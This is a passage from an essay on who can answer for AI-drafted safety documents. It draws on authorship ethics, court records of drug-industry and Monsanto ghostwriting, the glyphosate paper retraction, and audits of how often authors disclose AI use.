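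| Disclose both roles | Yes | Yes |
| Vouch for every part | Mostly, with specialists' help | No |

The manager can fully meet only the two conditions that can be met with a signature and a sentence. Even the engineer's position differs from Jones's, because a hazard analysis depends heavily on completeness. Jones supplied the thesis, which is usually the main contribution of a philosophy paper. The main contribution of a hazard analysis is noticing the hazards, which the engineer may have left to the AI. Reading the draft carefully will help her find errors in it, but may not reveal the hazards it omits. To contribute as much as Jones did, she might need to write her own list of hazards before seeing the AI's.

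Hurshman and colleagues recognise that Jones probably has to check more than Smith does. They cite a 2023 test in which only 7% of the references ChatGPT gave in medical papers were correct and 47% were invented. They also cite later work on clinical notes that found a hallucination rate of 1–2%, similar to the human error rate. As models make fewer errors, the amount Jones has to check should become closer to what Smith has to check, although a model still cannot explain its work to an inquiry as a junior colleague could.

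### How much must the person understand?

Vouching for every part is a lot to ask. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, points out that many human authors could not do it. In large medical studies, one person may analyse the data without understanding the hypothesis, and sometimes nobody can answer for the whole paper. He sees three options:

- Stop requiring authors to be accountable, in which case AI systems may already qualify as authors.
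- Apply the existing criteria strictly, which would disqualify many current authors.
- Hold each author accountable only for their own contribution.

Dropping accountability makes little sense for a safety case, because people rely on the case to decide whether something is safe. Requiring one person to understand everything would make large safety cases almost impossible to sign. The third option, making different specialists responsible for different parts, is close to what nuclear operators already do. It can work with AI drafting if a qualified person takes responsibility for each part the AI wrote, but someone also has to check that the parts fit together. Otherwise, the pump and electrical specialists could each approve their own section of the resin analysis without noticing the shared supply.

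Udo Schuklenk, a long-serving editor of the journal *Bioethics*, argues in *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026) that editors should stop asking who wrote what because they cannot find out reliably. AI detectors are easy to defeat, and nobody can verify authors' own reports. Schuklenk argues that a journal instead needs a guarantor, an identifiable person who vouches for the claims and sources and accepts professional consequences if they are false. This is attractive for safety documents because it applies however the text was produced. But a journal's reviewers can also judge whether a paper's argument is sound, whereas a risk assessment may have no reviewer other than the person who signs it. The threat of consequences gives that person a reason to check the assessment, but not the time or expertise to do so.

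In *The Ghost in the Machine*, the research consultant Ch. Mahmood Anwar proposes testing whether authors understand their AI-drafted text. Those who cannot defend a section's core claims or trace its sources should rewrite or substantiate it. He also wants authors to be able to reproduce what the AI generated, but one reader objected that the same prompt can give a different answer each time. The test of understanding is more useful because a regulator could ask the resin engineer why the analysis treats the backup pump as independent, and she would have to find the answer or admit that she didn't know.

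### Full blame and little credit

Someone who signs a document written with AI may deserve blame if it is bad without deserving much praise if it is good. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argue for this asymmetry in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* (2023). Their co-author John Danaher quotes the central idea on his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2023): negligence or recklessness can be enough for blame, even without intent to harm, whereas credit requires something like effort or talent. AI reduces the effort a good result takes but not the care users owe to other people. Another co-author, Julian Koplin, told the University of Oxford (2023) that people should be accountable for the accuracy of the AI-generated text they use.

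This asymmetry seems right for the resin engineer. If the plant runs safely for 20 years, she deserves little praise for two hours of editing, and if it explodes, she cannot defend herself by saying that AI wrote the section on cooling. It seems less fair to Dana Holt, the temporary manager who had one evening to approve the solvent assessment. Blaming someone for negligence assumes that they could have been more careful, and Holt could not have checked the ventilation calculations in time. She may have been wrong to sign at all, but whoever gave her one evening was probably more negligent. The asymmetry shows that using AI is a poor excuse for a bad document, but not that the signatory is always the main person to blame.

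How the AI was trained may also matter. In *Credit and blame for AI-generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) ask whether people can take more credit when they use a model trained on their own earlier work. If an engineer trained a model on her past hazard analyses, its draft might reflect more of her skill. But she would still have to find out the facts about the current plant, such as what powers its pumps.

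If signers get full blame and little credit, careful people might insist on enough time to check the text. Or they might avoid the job, leaving it to people with less to lose.

### Naming the AI as an author

The best argument for naming the AI is that readers should know who or what did the work. Hurshman and colleagues do not commit to a policy, but they point out an unfairness in the current one. In their example, Smith is listed after Charlie, a person who wrote the first draft of their paper. Jones did as much work as Smith but is listed as the sole author because a model wrote her first draft. Since universities use the order of names to judge contributions, listing the model would give them a more accurate picture. In a safety document, it could also help investigators trace the source of an error.

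A name on a safety document is supposed to show who can answer for it. The ICMJE bars AI from authorship because AI cannot be responsible for the work, and Levy agrees that AI cannot answer for it. Naming the AI might also make the humans less answerable by giving them something else to blame. The argument from fairness is weaker for safety documents, since few engineers' careers depend on where they appear in a list of names.

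Uebel and Hamamra (2026), in *Authorship After Generative AI*, reject AI authorship on historical grounds. They argue that creative work has always depended on archives, infrastructure and other people's labour, which the image of the solitary author hides. A writer who needs a lot of help is therefore nothing new, and companies can record that help without calling the AI an author. Anwar suggests detailed statements, for example that a language model helped to draft 70% of the introduction. A similar note on the cooling section would give investigators the information they need, and the engineer's name would still be the only one in the approval box.

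### Making the organisation answer

Another proposal is to make the company answer for the document without requiring proof that a particular employee was at fault. Thompson identifies two advantages usually claimed for holding organisations responsible: it avoids blaming individuals unfairly, and the organisation is best able to compensate victims and make reforms. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can be a moral agent, but he notes that a court can fine one either way. The approach suits AI drafting particularly well, because an injured worker would not have to find out whether the model, the engineer or the manager introduced the mistake. It would also give the company a reason not to hire people like Holt to take the blame.

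Thompson objects to holding *only* the organisation responsible, because its members will bear any penalty, whatever their part in the failure, and individuals will have to carry out the reforms. He criticises the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 for choosing not to assign individual blame. One of its co-chairs later said that a list of bad actors would have "blown the commission apart". Thompson accepts that the political pressures were real, but thinks an analysis that ignores individuals is a poor guide for future decision makers.

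A company can also pay without explaining anything. In 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Prosecutors decided the company was not criminally liable, and it settled with her family without admitting liability. The safety driver, who was distracted, pleaded guilty to endangerment. Ryan and colleagues call the settlement a missed opportunity to test questions of liability and responsibility, and note that settling can keep a company's operations from being examined in court. If the resin company settled in the same way, the injured workers would be compensated but might never learn why the analysis relied on the backup pump. Compensation without proof of fault would work better alongside a separate duty to investigate and explain.

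### Mapping responsibility in the safety case

Ryan and colleagues, a team led from the University of York, propose working out before an accident happens who is responsible for what, and including the result in the safety case. They draw a diagram linking people, organisations and AI systems to the decisions, actions and omissions for which they are responsible. Each link shows the type of responsibility, such as a task, a moral obligation or legal liability.

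In this method, the analyst first draws a diagram showing who is supposed to do what. The analyst then adds words such as "late", "insufficient" or "part of" to each task, considers what would happen if the task failed in that way, and changes the diagram's links accordingly. A person who failed at a task might become morally answerable for the result, but an AI system can only be a cause of it. The diagram can therefore show a harmful failure for which no human is answerable, or a person who would take the blame for several other people's failures.

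Ryan and colleagues try this on an AI tool that predicts whether patients with diabetes are at high risk of complications such as a heart attack. The tool was trained on ordinary patient records, in which patients from less deprived areas outnumbered those from more deprived areas by about 20 to 1. Around 15% of the data was missing for the more deprived group, compared with 5% for the other. No clinic had been responsible for collecting data to train an AI, so nobody had the job of correcting the imbalance. Ryan and colleagues give that job to the developer. A doctor who relied on a bad prediction could still take the blame, but would at least know when to be suspicious of the tool.

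Their method covers AI that operates inside a safety-critical system and excludes general models such as ChatGPT, but extending it to drafting would be easy. A diagram for the resin analysis would link the AI to "identify causes of cooling failure" and the engineer to "review the draft". Adding "insufficient" to the first task would raise the question of who would notice a missing cause. If it was the engineer, the next question would be whether two hours was enough for the review.

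The diagrams also have weaknesses. In the Tempe example, several tasks belong to Uber as a whole because the accident report did not name individuals, so the problem of many hands remains. Ryan and colleagues have not yet settled when a contributor is morally answerable rather than merely a cause. Experts have responded positively to the method, but nobody had tried it on a real safety case when Ryan and colleagues described it. A company could also draw a diagram that assigns every task to somebody without giving those people time to do the work.

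### Which questions need evidence

Matthias and Hurshman and colleagues reach different conclusions, but both conclusions depend heavily on whether a person can check what the machine did. Matthias thought this was often impossible or too expensive, whereas Hurshman and colleagues imagine a professor who does it properly. Philosophical argument can establish that someone like Jones is able to answer for a text she did not write, and that an AI system's name is no substitute for hers, but not whether the people who sign safety documents are more like Jones or more like Holt.

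Hurshman and colleagues say that it is an empirical question whether accepting AI-drafted papers would lead to careless ones. They say researchers under pressure to publish might skip the checks, people who stop writing might lose the ability to criticise a draft, and AI might attract authors who never had that ability. In a factory, production deadlines, engineers who no longer analyse hazards themselves and untrained managers could similarly lead to careless analyses.

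Studies could also examine how long a proper check takes compared with writing the document, whether reviewers notice what a fluent draft leaves out, and whether they check more carefully when they could be blamed for errors. If the answers are discouraging, the senior-author analogy could still be right about what counts as authorship, but it would be a poor reason to trust a signature.

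## What court documents show about ghostwritten drug and chemical safety papers

A signed document looks the same whether the signatory spent a month on it or ten minutes, and outsiders rarely learn what the signature involved, except mainly through lawsuits. In an American civil case, each side can demand the other's internal records, which sometimes include the drafts, prices and emails behind a publication. Two large collections of such records, one about a hormone treatment and one about a weedkiller, show in unusual detail how people came to sign work that others had drafted.

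### What lawsuits can and can't reveal

The hormone documents come from lawsuits against the drug company Wyeth. More than 14,000 plaintiffs brought claims over breast cancer that developed during treatment with Prempro, Wyeth's hormone pill for menopausal symptoms. Jim Szaller, one of their lawyers, noticed that the records Wyeth handed over described a ghostwriting operation. The journal *PLoS Medicine* and the *New York Times* asked the court to release them. A federal judge agreed in July 2009, and about 1,500 documents became public. The PLoS Medicine editors (2009), in *Ghostwriting*, admitted that they posted the files before analysing them in detail because they wanted others to start reading.

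The weedkiller documents come from lawsuits against Monsanto, the maker of Roundup, by plaintiffs who blamed the product for non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer. Krimsky and Gillam (2018), in *Roundup litigation discovery documents*, report that Monsanto gave the plaintiffs' lawyers millions of pages, many of which became public through the court.

Emails like these are good evidence of how people worked, because the senders did not expect outsiders to read them. But they come only from companies that were sued, and the lawyers who searched the files were looking for misconduct. They had little reason to pick out an email showing that an academic had rewritten a whole draft. Some people who later wrote about the files also had a stake in them. Adriane Fugh-Berman, who analysed the Wyeth documents, had been a paid expert witness in the litigation, though nobody paid her for the article. Carey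 Gillam worked for U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group. The archives can therefore show how ghostwriting works, but estimating how common it is requires surveys.

### How Wyeth produced its articles

DesignWrite, a company that produces articles and events for drug firms, did much of the writing. Fugh-Berman (2010), in *The Haunting of Medical Journals*, describes the usual sequence:

1. DesignWrite wrote a first draft and sent it to Wyeth.
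2. Wyeth commented, and DesignWrite worked the comments into a second draft.
3. DesignWrite sent this draft, which Wyeth had now approved, to the academic who would appear as the author.
4. DesignWrite added the academic's comments, if there were any, and helped to submit the paper to a journal.

Sometimes the company approved a manuscript before anyone had chosen the academic who would be named as its author. In November 2003, a DesignWrite writer thanked colleagues for approving manuscripts on another of Wyeth's hormone products, then said that one manuscript could not move forward because there was "no word on authors".

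Fugh-Berman found these prices in the files:

| Work | DesignWrite's price |
|---|---|
| Report of a clinical trial | $25,000 |
| Review article | $20,000, later $25,000 |
| Conference abstract | $4,000 |
| Editing a manuscript that someone else wrote | $10,000 |
| Editing an abstract that someone else wrote | $2,000 |

She found no evidence that the academics received any payment for being authors. Presumably the publication was reward enough.

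Between 1997 and 2003, DesignWrite produced over 50 peer-reviewed publications and more than 50 abstracts and posters on this family of drugs. In 2002 Wyeth's managers asked for at least one study a month.

Much of this work was meant to reassure doctors about breast cancer. At a planning meeting in 2000, someone suggested the academic John Eden as author of a paper questioning whether progestins, one of the two types of hormone in Prempro, cause the disease. DesignWrite told the ghostwriter to explain why progestins "may not be responsible". In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, a large randomised trial, showed that hormone therapy increased the risk of breast cancer and stroke. Eden's paper, published in May 2003, described the population studies as inconsistent and found no physiological basis for implicating progestin.

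Wyeth also paid for a journal supplement on hormones and breast health. It was based on a meeting of experts that Wyeth held in Philadelphia in April 2001. Wyeth and DesignWrite had chosen the speakers, topics and "key messages", and DesignWrite then turned the speakers' slides into articles. One planned message was that the many studies of breast cancer risk, taken together, did not prove that hormones caused the disease. The published article went further, concluding that any increase in risk "must be small". The meeting, the supplement and its accreditation as medical education cost Wyeth $413,140.60, or about $3 for each of the 128,000 physicians who received a copy.

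Readers of the supplement learned that Wyeth had provided an "unrestricted educational grant" and that the opinions belonged to the authors, but not that DesignWrite was involved or had received $25,000 per article. Disclosing who paid for a document does not replace disclosing who drafted it.

Fugh-Berman thinks marketing messages in credible journals almost certainly contributed to millions of women using hormones they had no medical need for. This seems likely, since Wyeth probably wouldn't have kept paying for articles it thought had no effect. But the files don't show how many prescriptions resulted, only what the company intended and what the journals printed.

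### What the named authors did

Some academics signed the drafts they received, while others disputed them. Karen Mittleman, who supervised DesignWrite's writers, explained the arrangement in an email to Sandra Leiblum, whom the firm wanted for an article on menopause and sexuality: "The beauty of this process is that we become your postdocs!" She promised Leiblum complete editorial control. Leiblum seemed puzzled and asked whether she would be more of an editor than a writer.

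Mittleman's pitch is more or less the senior-author analogy, made years before language models. But in Hurshman and colleagues' example, Professor Smith gave her junior colleague the idea for the paper, whereas Leiblum received an outline from DesignWrite. Leiblum found many factual errors in the outline and thought it overemphasised hormones at the expense of relationships. She would not agree to be an author until DesignWrite had made the many changes she wanted.

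This was surely a critical review by ICMJE's second criterion. Yet Fugh-Berman lists the published article among those that carried Wyeth's messages, because it linked the loss of estrogen to lower self-esteem and reduced sexual desire. Leiblum may well have agreed with that link. It's also possible that a reviewer who starts from someone else's outline will correct the errors and leave the emphasis largely intact.

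Other authors had mixed success in controlling their papers. DesignWrite told one of its writers that an author's additions would "probably have to stay no matter what", but the same author later tried and failed to credit the ghostwriter as a co-author. Another author submitted his manuscript to a journal without asking, and DesignWrite sent him an updated draft, hoping he would incorporate the revisions. Wyeth let a third author shorten a paper on bone loss as long as it kept the message that hormones were the most cost-effective treatment.

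In 1999, a colleague asked Gerald Burr, a Wyeth employee, whether the company could reuse papers it had already commissioned. Burr advised giving the new authors Mittleman's version from before the original author had modified it, which would discard the original author's contribution. His reason was that Wyeth owned that draft but not the published article.

All of these authors were identifiable, which is one of the four conditions for answering for a document, but a reader who looked them up would not have found the company behind the text. Their ability to explain the work, another of the conditions, must have varied a lot. Leiblum could probably have defended most of her article, whereas someone who returned a draft without comments would have known little beyond what was on the page.

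The academics had more power than Dana Holt, the temporary manager who signed a solvent assessment she could not delay because a tanker was due in the morning. They could refuse to sign, and they had no such deadline. However, a refusal might only have led DesignWrite to look for someone else to sign. Its staff moved academics between articles as convenient, and one of its documents described the planned reviews as "opinion leader–endorsed".

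Peer review was the weakest check. A journal's reviewers are supposed to question the author, but DesignWrite's writers often drafted the replies. When one reviewer wanted to change a statement that there was no definitive causal link between estrogen and breast cancer, a ghostwriter the journal did not know about answered that the suggestion was "not justified".

Lawsuits over Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck withdrew in 2004 because of heart risks, produced a similar archive. Joseph Ross and colleagues used it for a 2008 case study of guest authorship and ghostwriting. Here too, readers could see who was named as an author but not how much that person knew or had been free to change, and the question arose only because of a lawsuit. The PLoS Medicine editors cite the Vioxx documents as proof that ghostwriting can lead to injuries and deaths by misinforming doctors and patients. It is hard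 to know how much of the harm the ghostwriting caused, since a company can also mislead people under its own name.

### The glyphosate risk assessment

The weedkiller case is closer to industrial safety because the disputed paper was a risk assessment. In 2000, *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of Roundup and its active ingredient, glyphosate. The named authors were Gary Williams, a pathologist at New York Medical College, and two toxicologists, Robert Kroes of the University of Utrecht and Ian Munro of the Canadian firm Cantox. They concluded that Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans" under present and expected conditions of use.

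Fifteen years later, Monsanto staff expected an unfavorable finding from the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, and discussed publishing papers in response. In February 2015 William Heydens, a Monsanto scientist, suggested that the company "ghost-write" sections of one paper. Outside scientists "would just edit & sign their names so to speak", which would keep the cost down. He reminded his colleagues that they had handled the Williams, Kroes and Munro paper this way.

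In March 2015 IARC classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". According to Krimsky and Gillam, the agency found limited evidence in studies of people and sufficient evidence in laboratory animals. Some coverage gives the weaker category, "possibly carcinogenic". Many regulators disagree with IARC, and PBS News' *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (2026) describes researchers as still divided in December 2026.

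Heydens's email became public in March 2017, when the court released a batch of documents (Fortune, 2017). It is damaging, but it is a passing remark about something that happened 15 years earlier, and "so to speak" leaves some room for interpretation. An email from the time supports it. In May 2000, Monsanto's Lisa Drake thanked seven employees for three years of "data collection, writing, review and relationship building" with the authors, as quoted in The New Lede's *Citing "serious ethical concerns," journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study*. Drake also mentioned a companion paper on the environment, so her email does not establish who wrote which parts of the risk assessment. Together, the emails make it very likely that Monsanto staff wrote some of the text, but not that the three authors contributed nothing.

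The revelation had little effect on how people used the paper. Alexander Kaurov, a researcher in New Zealand, and the historian of science Naomi Oreskes studied its influence and summarised their findings in *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (Undark, 2025). The ghostwritten paper was among the 0.1% most cited academic works on glyphosate, and the vast majority of papers citing it did not mention its origins. Government health bodies in the United States and New Zealand cited it without caveats even after 2017. On Wikipedia, several editors tried to add a note about the ghostwriting, but more senior editors removed it, arguing that the paper could be used because a peer-reviewed journal had published it and never retracted it.

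The journal had not retracted it because nobody had asked. Kaurov and Oreskes did so in July 2025. Martin van den Berg, the co-editor-in-chief, told Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) that theirs was the first complaint to reach his desk. His investigation took a month, and the retraction notice appeared in November 2025. He gave several reasons:

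- Monsanto employees had apparently helped to write the paper without being named as authors, and it was unclear which parts they wrote.
- Monsanto may have paid the authors for their work, which they had not disclosed.
- The conclusions about cancer relied only on unpublished Monsanto studies, although other long-term studies existed.

Van den Berg took no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer. He tried to contact Williams, the only surviving author, but received no reply.

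### The case against the retraction

Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, says Monsanto's involvement "did not rise to the level of authorship" and that the paper disclosed it. The acknowledgements thank Monsanto scientists for "significant contributions" to the exposure assessments and "many other discussions", and name key personnel who gave "scientific support". A reader might not take this to mean that company staff had drafted parts of the paper. New York Medical College investigated and said in 2017 that it had found "no evidence" that Williams had broken its policy against putting his name to ghostwritten work.

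The most detailed defence comes from 66 researchers, many of them toxicologists, who published an editorial in July 2026 calling for the journal to reverse its decision. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, make four main arguments:

- Van den Berg identified no scientific error and no proven fraud.
- Competitors owned the studies that the authors left out, so Monsanto could not have shared them, and the paper disclosed this limitation.
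- Later reviewers who had access to all the data reached similar conclusions.
- Van den Berg apparently did not ask the Monsanto scientists named in the acknowledgements what they had done.

The last complaint seems fair. Two of the authors were dead and the third was silent, so the Monsanto scientists were probably best able to explain how the paper came about.

Finding a ghostwriter does not prove a paper wrong. But readers could not inspect the unpublished studies, so they had to trust someone's judgement of them. It matters whether that judgement came from three outside scientists or from the manufacturer. The defence about competitors' data makes the three scientists look more honest, but no better able to answer for the conclusion. If they could see only what Monsanto was able to show them, they could not have explained what the other studies meant for the risk of cancer.

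Later reviews are good evidence that the missing studies would not have changed the conclusion, though they are weaker evidence than they seem. Borgert and colleagues cite a 2016 report by four expert panels, whose authors declared that no Monsanto employee had reviewed the panels' manuscripts before submission. Krimsky and Gillam quote emails in which Heydens edited the drafts and said what "should stay" and what "can go". In 2018 the journal that published the panels' work corrected the disclosures. Regulators' assessments are harder to dismiss. Borgert and colleagues say the European Food Safety Authority concluded that ghostwriting would not have altered its assessment. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) says it never relied on the 2000 paper, although it cited the paper in 2016.

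Christopher Borgert, the pharmacologist who organised the editorial, has consulted for Monsanto. Asked about Heydens's email in Undark's *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper* (2026), he said that if the named authors had only signed the paper, the Monsanto scientists probably should have been authors too, even by the standards of the time. He would not call it ghostwriting, because the acknowledgements mentioned the Monsanto scientists. He also said that people who knew Williams well laugh at the idea of anyone putting words in his mouth. Borgert and colleagues object that a fund linked to litigation campaigns against industry paid for Kaurov and Oreskes's study. Van den Berg has said he will not reverse the retraction.

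The 2000 paper does well on only the first of the four conditions. Its authors were identifiable, as were the company scientists they thanked. Nobody has shown publicly how much the authors understood or changed. Williams may have had real control over the text if he was as stubborn as his colleagues say, but the emails suggest that Monsanto regarded the authors' part as light editing. Several forums looked at the matter, but none got a public explanation from him. His college cleared him, the journal acted 25 years after publication, and the juries that awarded billions of dollars in damages were judging Monsanto, not the named authors.

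### Two more glyphosate papers

In 2026 the publisher Taylor & Francis began investigating two more papers, both in *Critical Reviews in Toxicology*. Helmut Greim led one, from 2015, and Larry Kier and David Kirkland wrote the other, from 2013. Kaurov told Retraction Watch that these two papers arguably matter more for regulation than the 2000 paper (*Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims*, 2026). Taylor & Francis does not appear to have announced an outcome by early December 2026.

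In an August 2015 memo summarising his work, the Monsanto toxicologist David Saltmiras said that he "ghost wrote" the Greim paper. But he is one of its named authors, so by the usual definition he was not a ghostwriter. Bayer says the paper clearly identified him as a Monsanto employee. If he wrote most of it, the other authors may not have done enough to qualify as authors. One of them, Christian Strupp, says that he and his colleagues stand by the paper's scientific integrity.

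Kirkland denies that the 2013 paper was ghostwritten. He says he and Kier were solely responsible for the writing, and that he thought it important to ignore any suggestions from glyphosate manufacturers. Heydens's email is poor evidence against him, because it mentions Kier and Kirkland only as possible names to put on a future paper. SEJ's *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a "Ghost Writer"* (2026) summarises a *Mother Jones* report on another piece of evidence, an internal EPA memo. According to the memo, the agency had known for nearly a decade that Monsanto ghostwrote an influential 2013 paper, apparently this one, and kept relying on it without telling the public. If the memo's author relied on the same court documents as everyone else, the memo adds little evidence. Bayer calls the allegations about both papers "absurd" and points out that one of the people urging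 retraction has been a paid expert for plaintiffs.

According to Courthouse News, plaintiffs also claimed that the EPA had accepted Kier and Kirkland's account of 17 studies of genetic damage without looking at the original reports. If so, the EPA relied on a summary without checking its basis, much as a hurried signatory does.

### Ghostwriters and AI drafters

The signatory's position carries over most directly to AI. The academic who received a Wyeth-approved draft and the engineer who receives an AI-drafted hazard analysis both start with a finished text whose contents someone or something else has chosen. Leiblum caught many errors in her outline, just as the resin engineer corrected valve numbers in her analysis. Both found it easier to fix what was on the page than to rethink what the document should cover.

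Both kinds of signatory may also lack the underlying data. Williams and his co-authors apparently had no way to get the competitors' studies, but the engineer can usually ask for the electrical drawings or inspect the pumps if her employer gives her the time.

Unlike DesignWrite's writers, who had a list of messages to convey, a language model gains nothing if a plant opens on schedule, but the person writing the prompt might benefit. A manager who asks for an assessment showing that the solvent tank is safe has done roughly what Wyeth did when it approved an outline. Concealment was not the only motive in the earlier cases, since Heydens recommended ghostwriting partly because it was cheaper.

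A biased drafter's work is in one respect easier to check than an AI system's. A physician who knew that Wyeth had commissioned an article would have known to check the part about breast cancer closely. An AI system's mistakes can be anywhere, including in sections where nobody has an interest in misleading the reader.

Cost is a larger difference between ghostwriting and AI drafting. Ghostwriting cost $20,000 or more per article, so it made sense only for products with large sales. A small workshop can have a chatbot draft its risk assessment for almost nothing, so AI drafting can spread to documents that nobody would have paid a ghostwriter to write. The number of people qualified to check those documents does not grow at the same rate. DesignWrite charged $10,000 to edit a manuscript, 40% of its top price for writing one. Editing is not the same as checking, but the price suggests that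 working carefully through someone else's text was not trivial.

Ghostwriting also left evidence because it involved many people. Writers, marketing staff and academics had to email each other, and lawyers could later question DesignWrite's employees under oath. A manager working alone with a chatbot doesn't have to email anyone. The prompts and drafts may survive, but only if the company keeps them.

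The most useful records are the draft the signatory first received and the version they signed, since comparing the two shows what they changed. The Wyeth files contain enough drafts and correspondence to show that Leiblum did real work. People still disagree about who wrote the glyphosate paper, partly because no such comparison has settled the question. Outsiders may also see fewer of these records in future, because cases that never go ahead don't produce archives. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled 7–2 to restrict thousands of lawsuits over Roundup's warning labels, according to Democracy Now!'s *Bayer/Monsanto Wins Roundup Case as Supreme Court Blocks Suit* (2026).

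In the dispute over the retraction, Borgert and colleagues disclose that AI helped them search for articles, assembled their summaries of various issues into a first rough draft, and checked the grammar. This disclosure is more informative than the acknowledgements in the paper they defend, because it explains where the draft came from. ICMJE recommends naming the AI tool, but they do not, nor do they say who checked that it had combined the summaries accurately. They accept sole responsibility for their views, and Borgert has defended those views in interviews, but a reader who doubted a particular passage would still have to work out which of the 66 authors to ask.

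## How often author lists and AI disclosures are accurate

To measure how common ghostwriting is, researchers have to compare the listed authors with the people who did the work, using papers that nobody has complained about. Several teams have done this for ghost and honorary authors since the 1990s. More recently, others have compared authors' AI disclosures with signs of AI use in their text.

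### Ghost authors

In 1998 Annette Flanagin and colleagues published a confidential survey of authors who had written for six medical journals. Based on their answers, 13% of 809 articles had ghost authors. A later survey suggested a figure of 11% for 362 Cochrane reviews, which summarise the evidence on medical treatments. The most common ghost authors of those reviews were members of the Cochrane editorial team who had helped enough to deserve authorship, not paid writers like DesignWrite's.

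*Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2007) cites both surveys but found a much higher figure by comparing documents. The researchers compared the protocols of 44 trials, written before the trials started, with the published reports. Companies had initiated all 44, and two Danish ethics committees had approved them in 1994–95. A trial had a ghost author if someone wrote the protocol, analysed the data or wrote the paper but was not named in the report, even in the acknowledgements. Ghost authors were found in 33 of the 44 trials (75%). Including people whom the report only thanked for such work raised the figure to 40 (91%).

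In 31 trials, the ghost authors were statisticians. Under 26 of the protocols, the company was to analyse the data or write up the results, yet only three of the 44 reports listed a statistician as an author. Five protocols identified their writers, all company employees. None of the five appeared in the published report, although one protocol included a promise to name its writer as an author. A reader with a question about the figures often could not have found the person best able to answer it.

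Part of the gap between 13% and 75% comes from self-reporting. Respondents to Flanagin's survey would have had to admit that their own paper had a ghost author, and 31% of those approached did not reply. The studies also covered different papers. Flanagin's sample included editorials and reviews, many of which presumably had no company involved, whereas every Danish trial did. Flanagin's respondents and Gøtzsche and colleagues may also have disagreed about who counts as a ghost author. A professor who regards the company's statistician as a service provider could honestly answer that nobody was missing from the author list, while Gøtzsche and colleagues would count that statistician as a ghost author.

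Comparing documents can also produce errors. Gøtzsche and colleagues could not rule out that a named company author who was not a statistician had analysed the data, so they may have overcounted ghost authors. They probably also missed some, because they had very little information about anyone other than statisticians. Their figure is better evidence than the surveys for company trials of the 1990s, but it would be a poor estimate for medical papers in general.

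### Honorary authors

Honorary authors are harder to find in documents because the evidence is work they did not do, so researchers mostly ask their co-authors. *Honorary authorship is highly prevalent in health sciences* (Meursinge Reynders, ter Riet and colleagues, 2024) combined 19 surveys that each asked researchers about one particular paper. The measured rate of honorary authorship depended heavily on which question the survey asked.

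| What the surveys asked | Surveys | Respondents | Respondents whose paper had an honorary co-author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did any co-author contribute too little? (no criteria given) | 6 | 2,758 | 26% |
| The same question, with reference to ICMJE's criteria | 11 | 4,272 | 18% |
| Did any co-author do only certain minor tasks? | 15 | 5,111 | 51% |

The second and third questions apply the same criteria, but in the second respondents judge whether a colleague met them, while in the third they only report what the colleague did. Meursinge Reynders and colleagues note that words such as "substantial" leave room for interpretation, and people seem to interpret them leniently.

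The 51% may be too high, because the list of minor tasks includes treating the cases used in the study. A surgeon who operated on the patients and then reviewed the paper could argue that the surgery counts as gathering data. One survey that used a different list found that 22% of co-authors had performed only one task on it. All the surveys also had weak methods. Only two had response rates of 50% or more, and Meursinge Reynders and colleagues rated their confidence in every result as low or critically low.

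Even so, the pattern is useful for anyone designing a sign-off form. People tend to answer "Did you review this analysis adequately?" as generously as they answer "Did your co-author contribute enough?" Asking the resin engineer which drawings she opened would probably produce a less flattering but more accurate answer.

### Audits of AI disclosure

AI drafting leaves no invoice for an audit to check, so most audits rely on detectors, programs that estimate from the wording whether AI produced a text. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) is the widest audit and covers every major field of research. In orthopaedics, *AI-Generated Text in Orthopaedic Research* (Sweeney, 2026) reports the largest gap between use and disclosure. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* (Evanko and Di Natale) is a study of cancer journals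 presented at the 2025 Peer Review Congress. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes a *Nature* report that identifies the detector used in the cancer-journal study as Pangram and gives the disclosure rate.

*Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied a single journal, *JAMA Network Open*. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* (Ans, Maggio and colleagues, 2026) looked only for disclosures and did not use a detector to find AI-generated text.

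| Audit | Sample | Detection method | Signs of AI | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | 5.2 million papers, 2021–2025; disclosures from 75,172 full texts since 2023 | Word frequencies in groups of papers | Roughly 17% in early 2025 | 0.1% of papers; 0.43% in early 2025 |
| Sweeney | 196 articles in 10 orthopaedic journals | Detection software | Nearly 90% of articles | 1% of articles |
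| Evanko and Di Natale | 46,500 abstracts submitted to 10 cancer journals, 2021–2024 | Pangram | 23% of abstracts in 2024 | Under 25% of authors disclosed their use |
| Wolfrath and colleagues | 7,251 articles in one journal, January 2022 to March 2025 | Originality.AI | 2.7% overall; 11.3% in the last month | 3.1% of flagged articles |
| Ans and colleagues | 2,046 articles in medical education journals, first half of 2025 | None | Unknown | 2.5% of articles |

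The disclosure rates are not directly comparable because some are shares of all papers, including those with nothing to disclose, while others are shares of the papers or authors that apparently used AI. He and Bu's figures allow both calculations. In early 2025, 0.43% of papers contained a disclosure, and about 40 papers showed statistical signs of AI use for every one that contained a disclosure.

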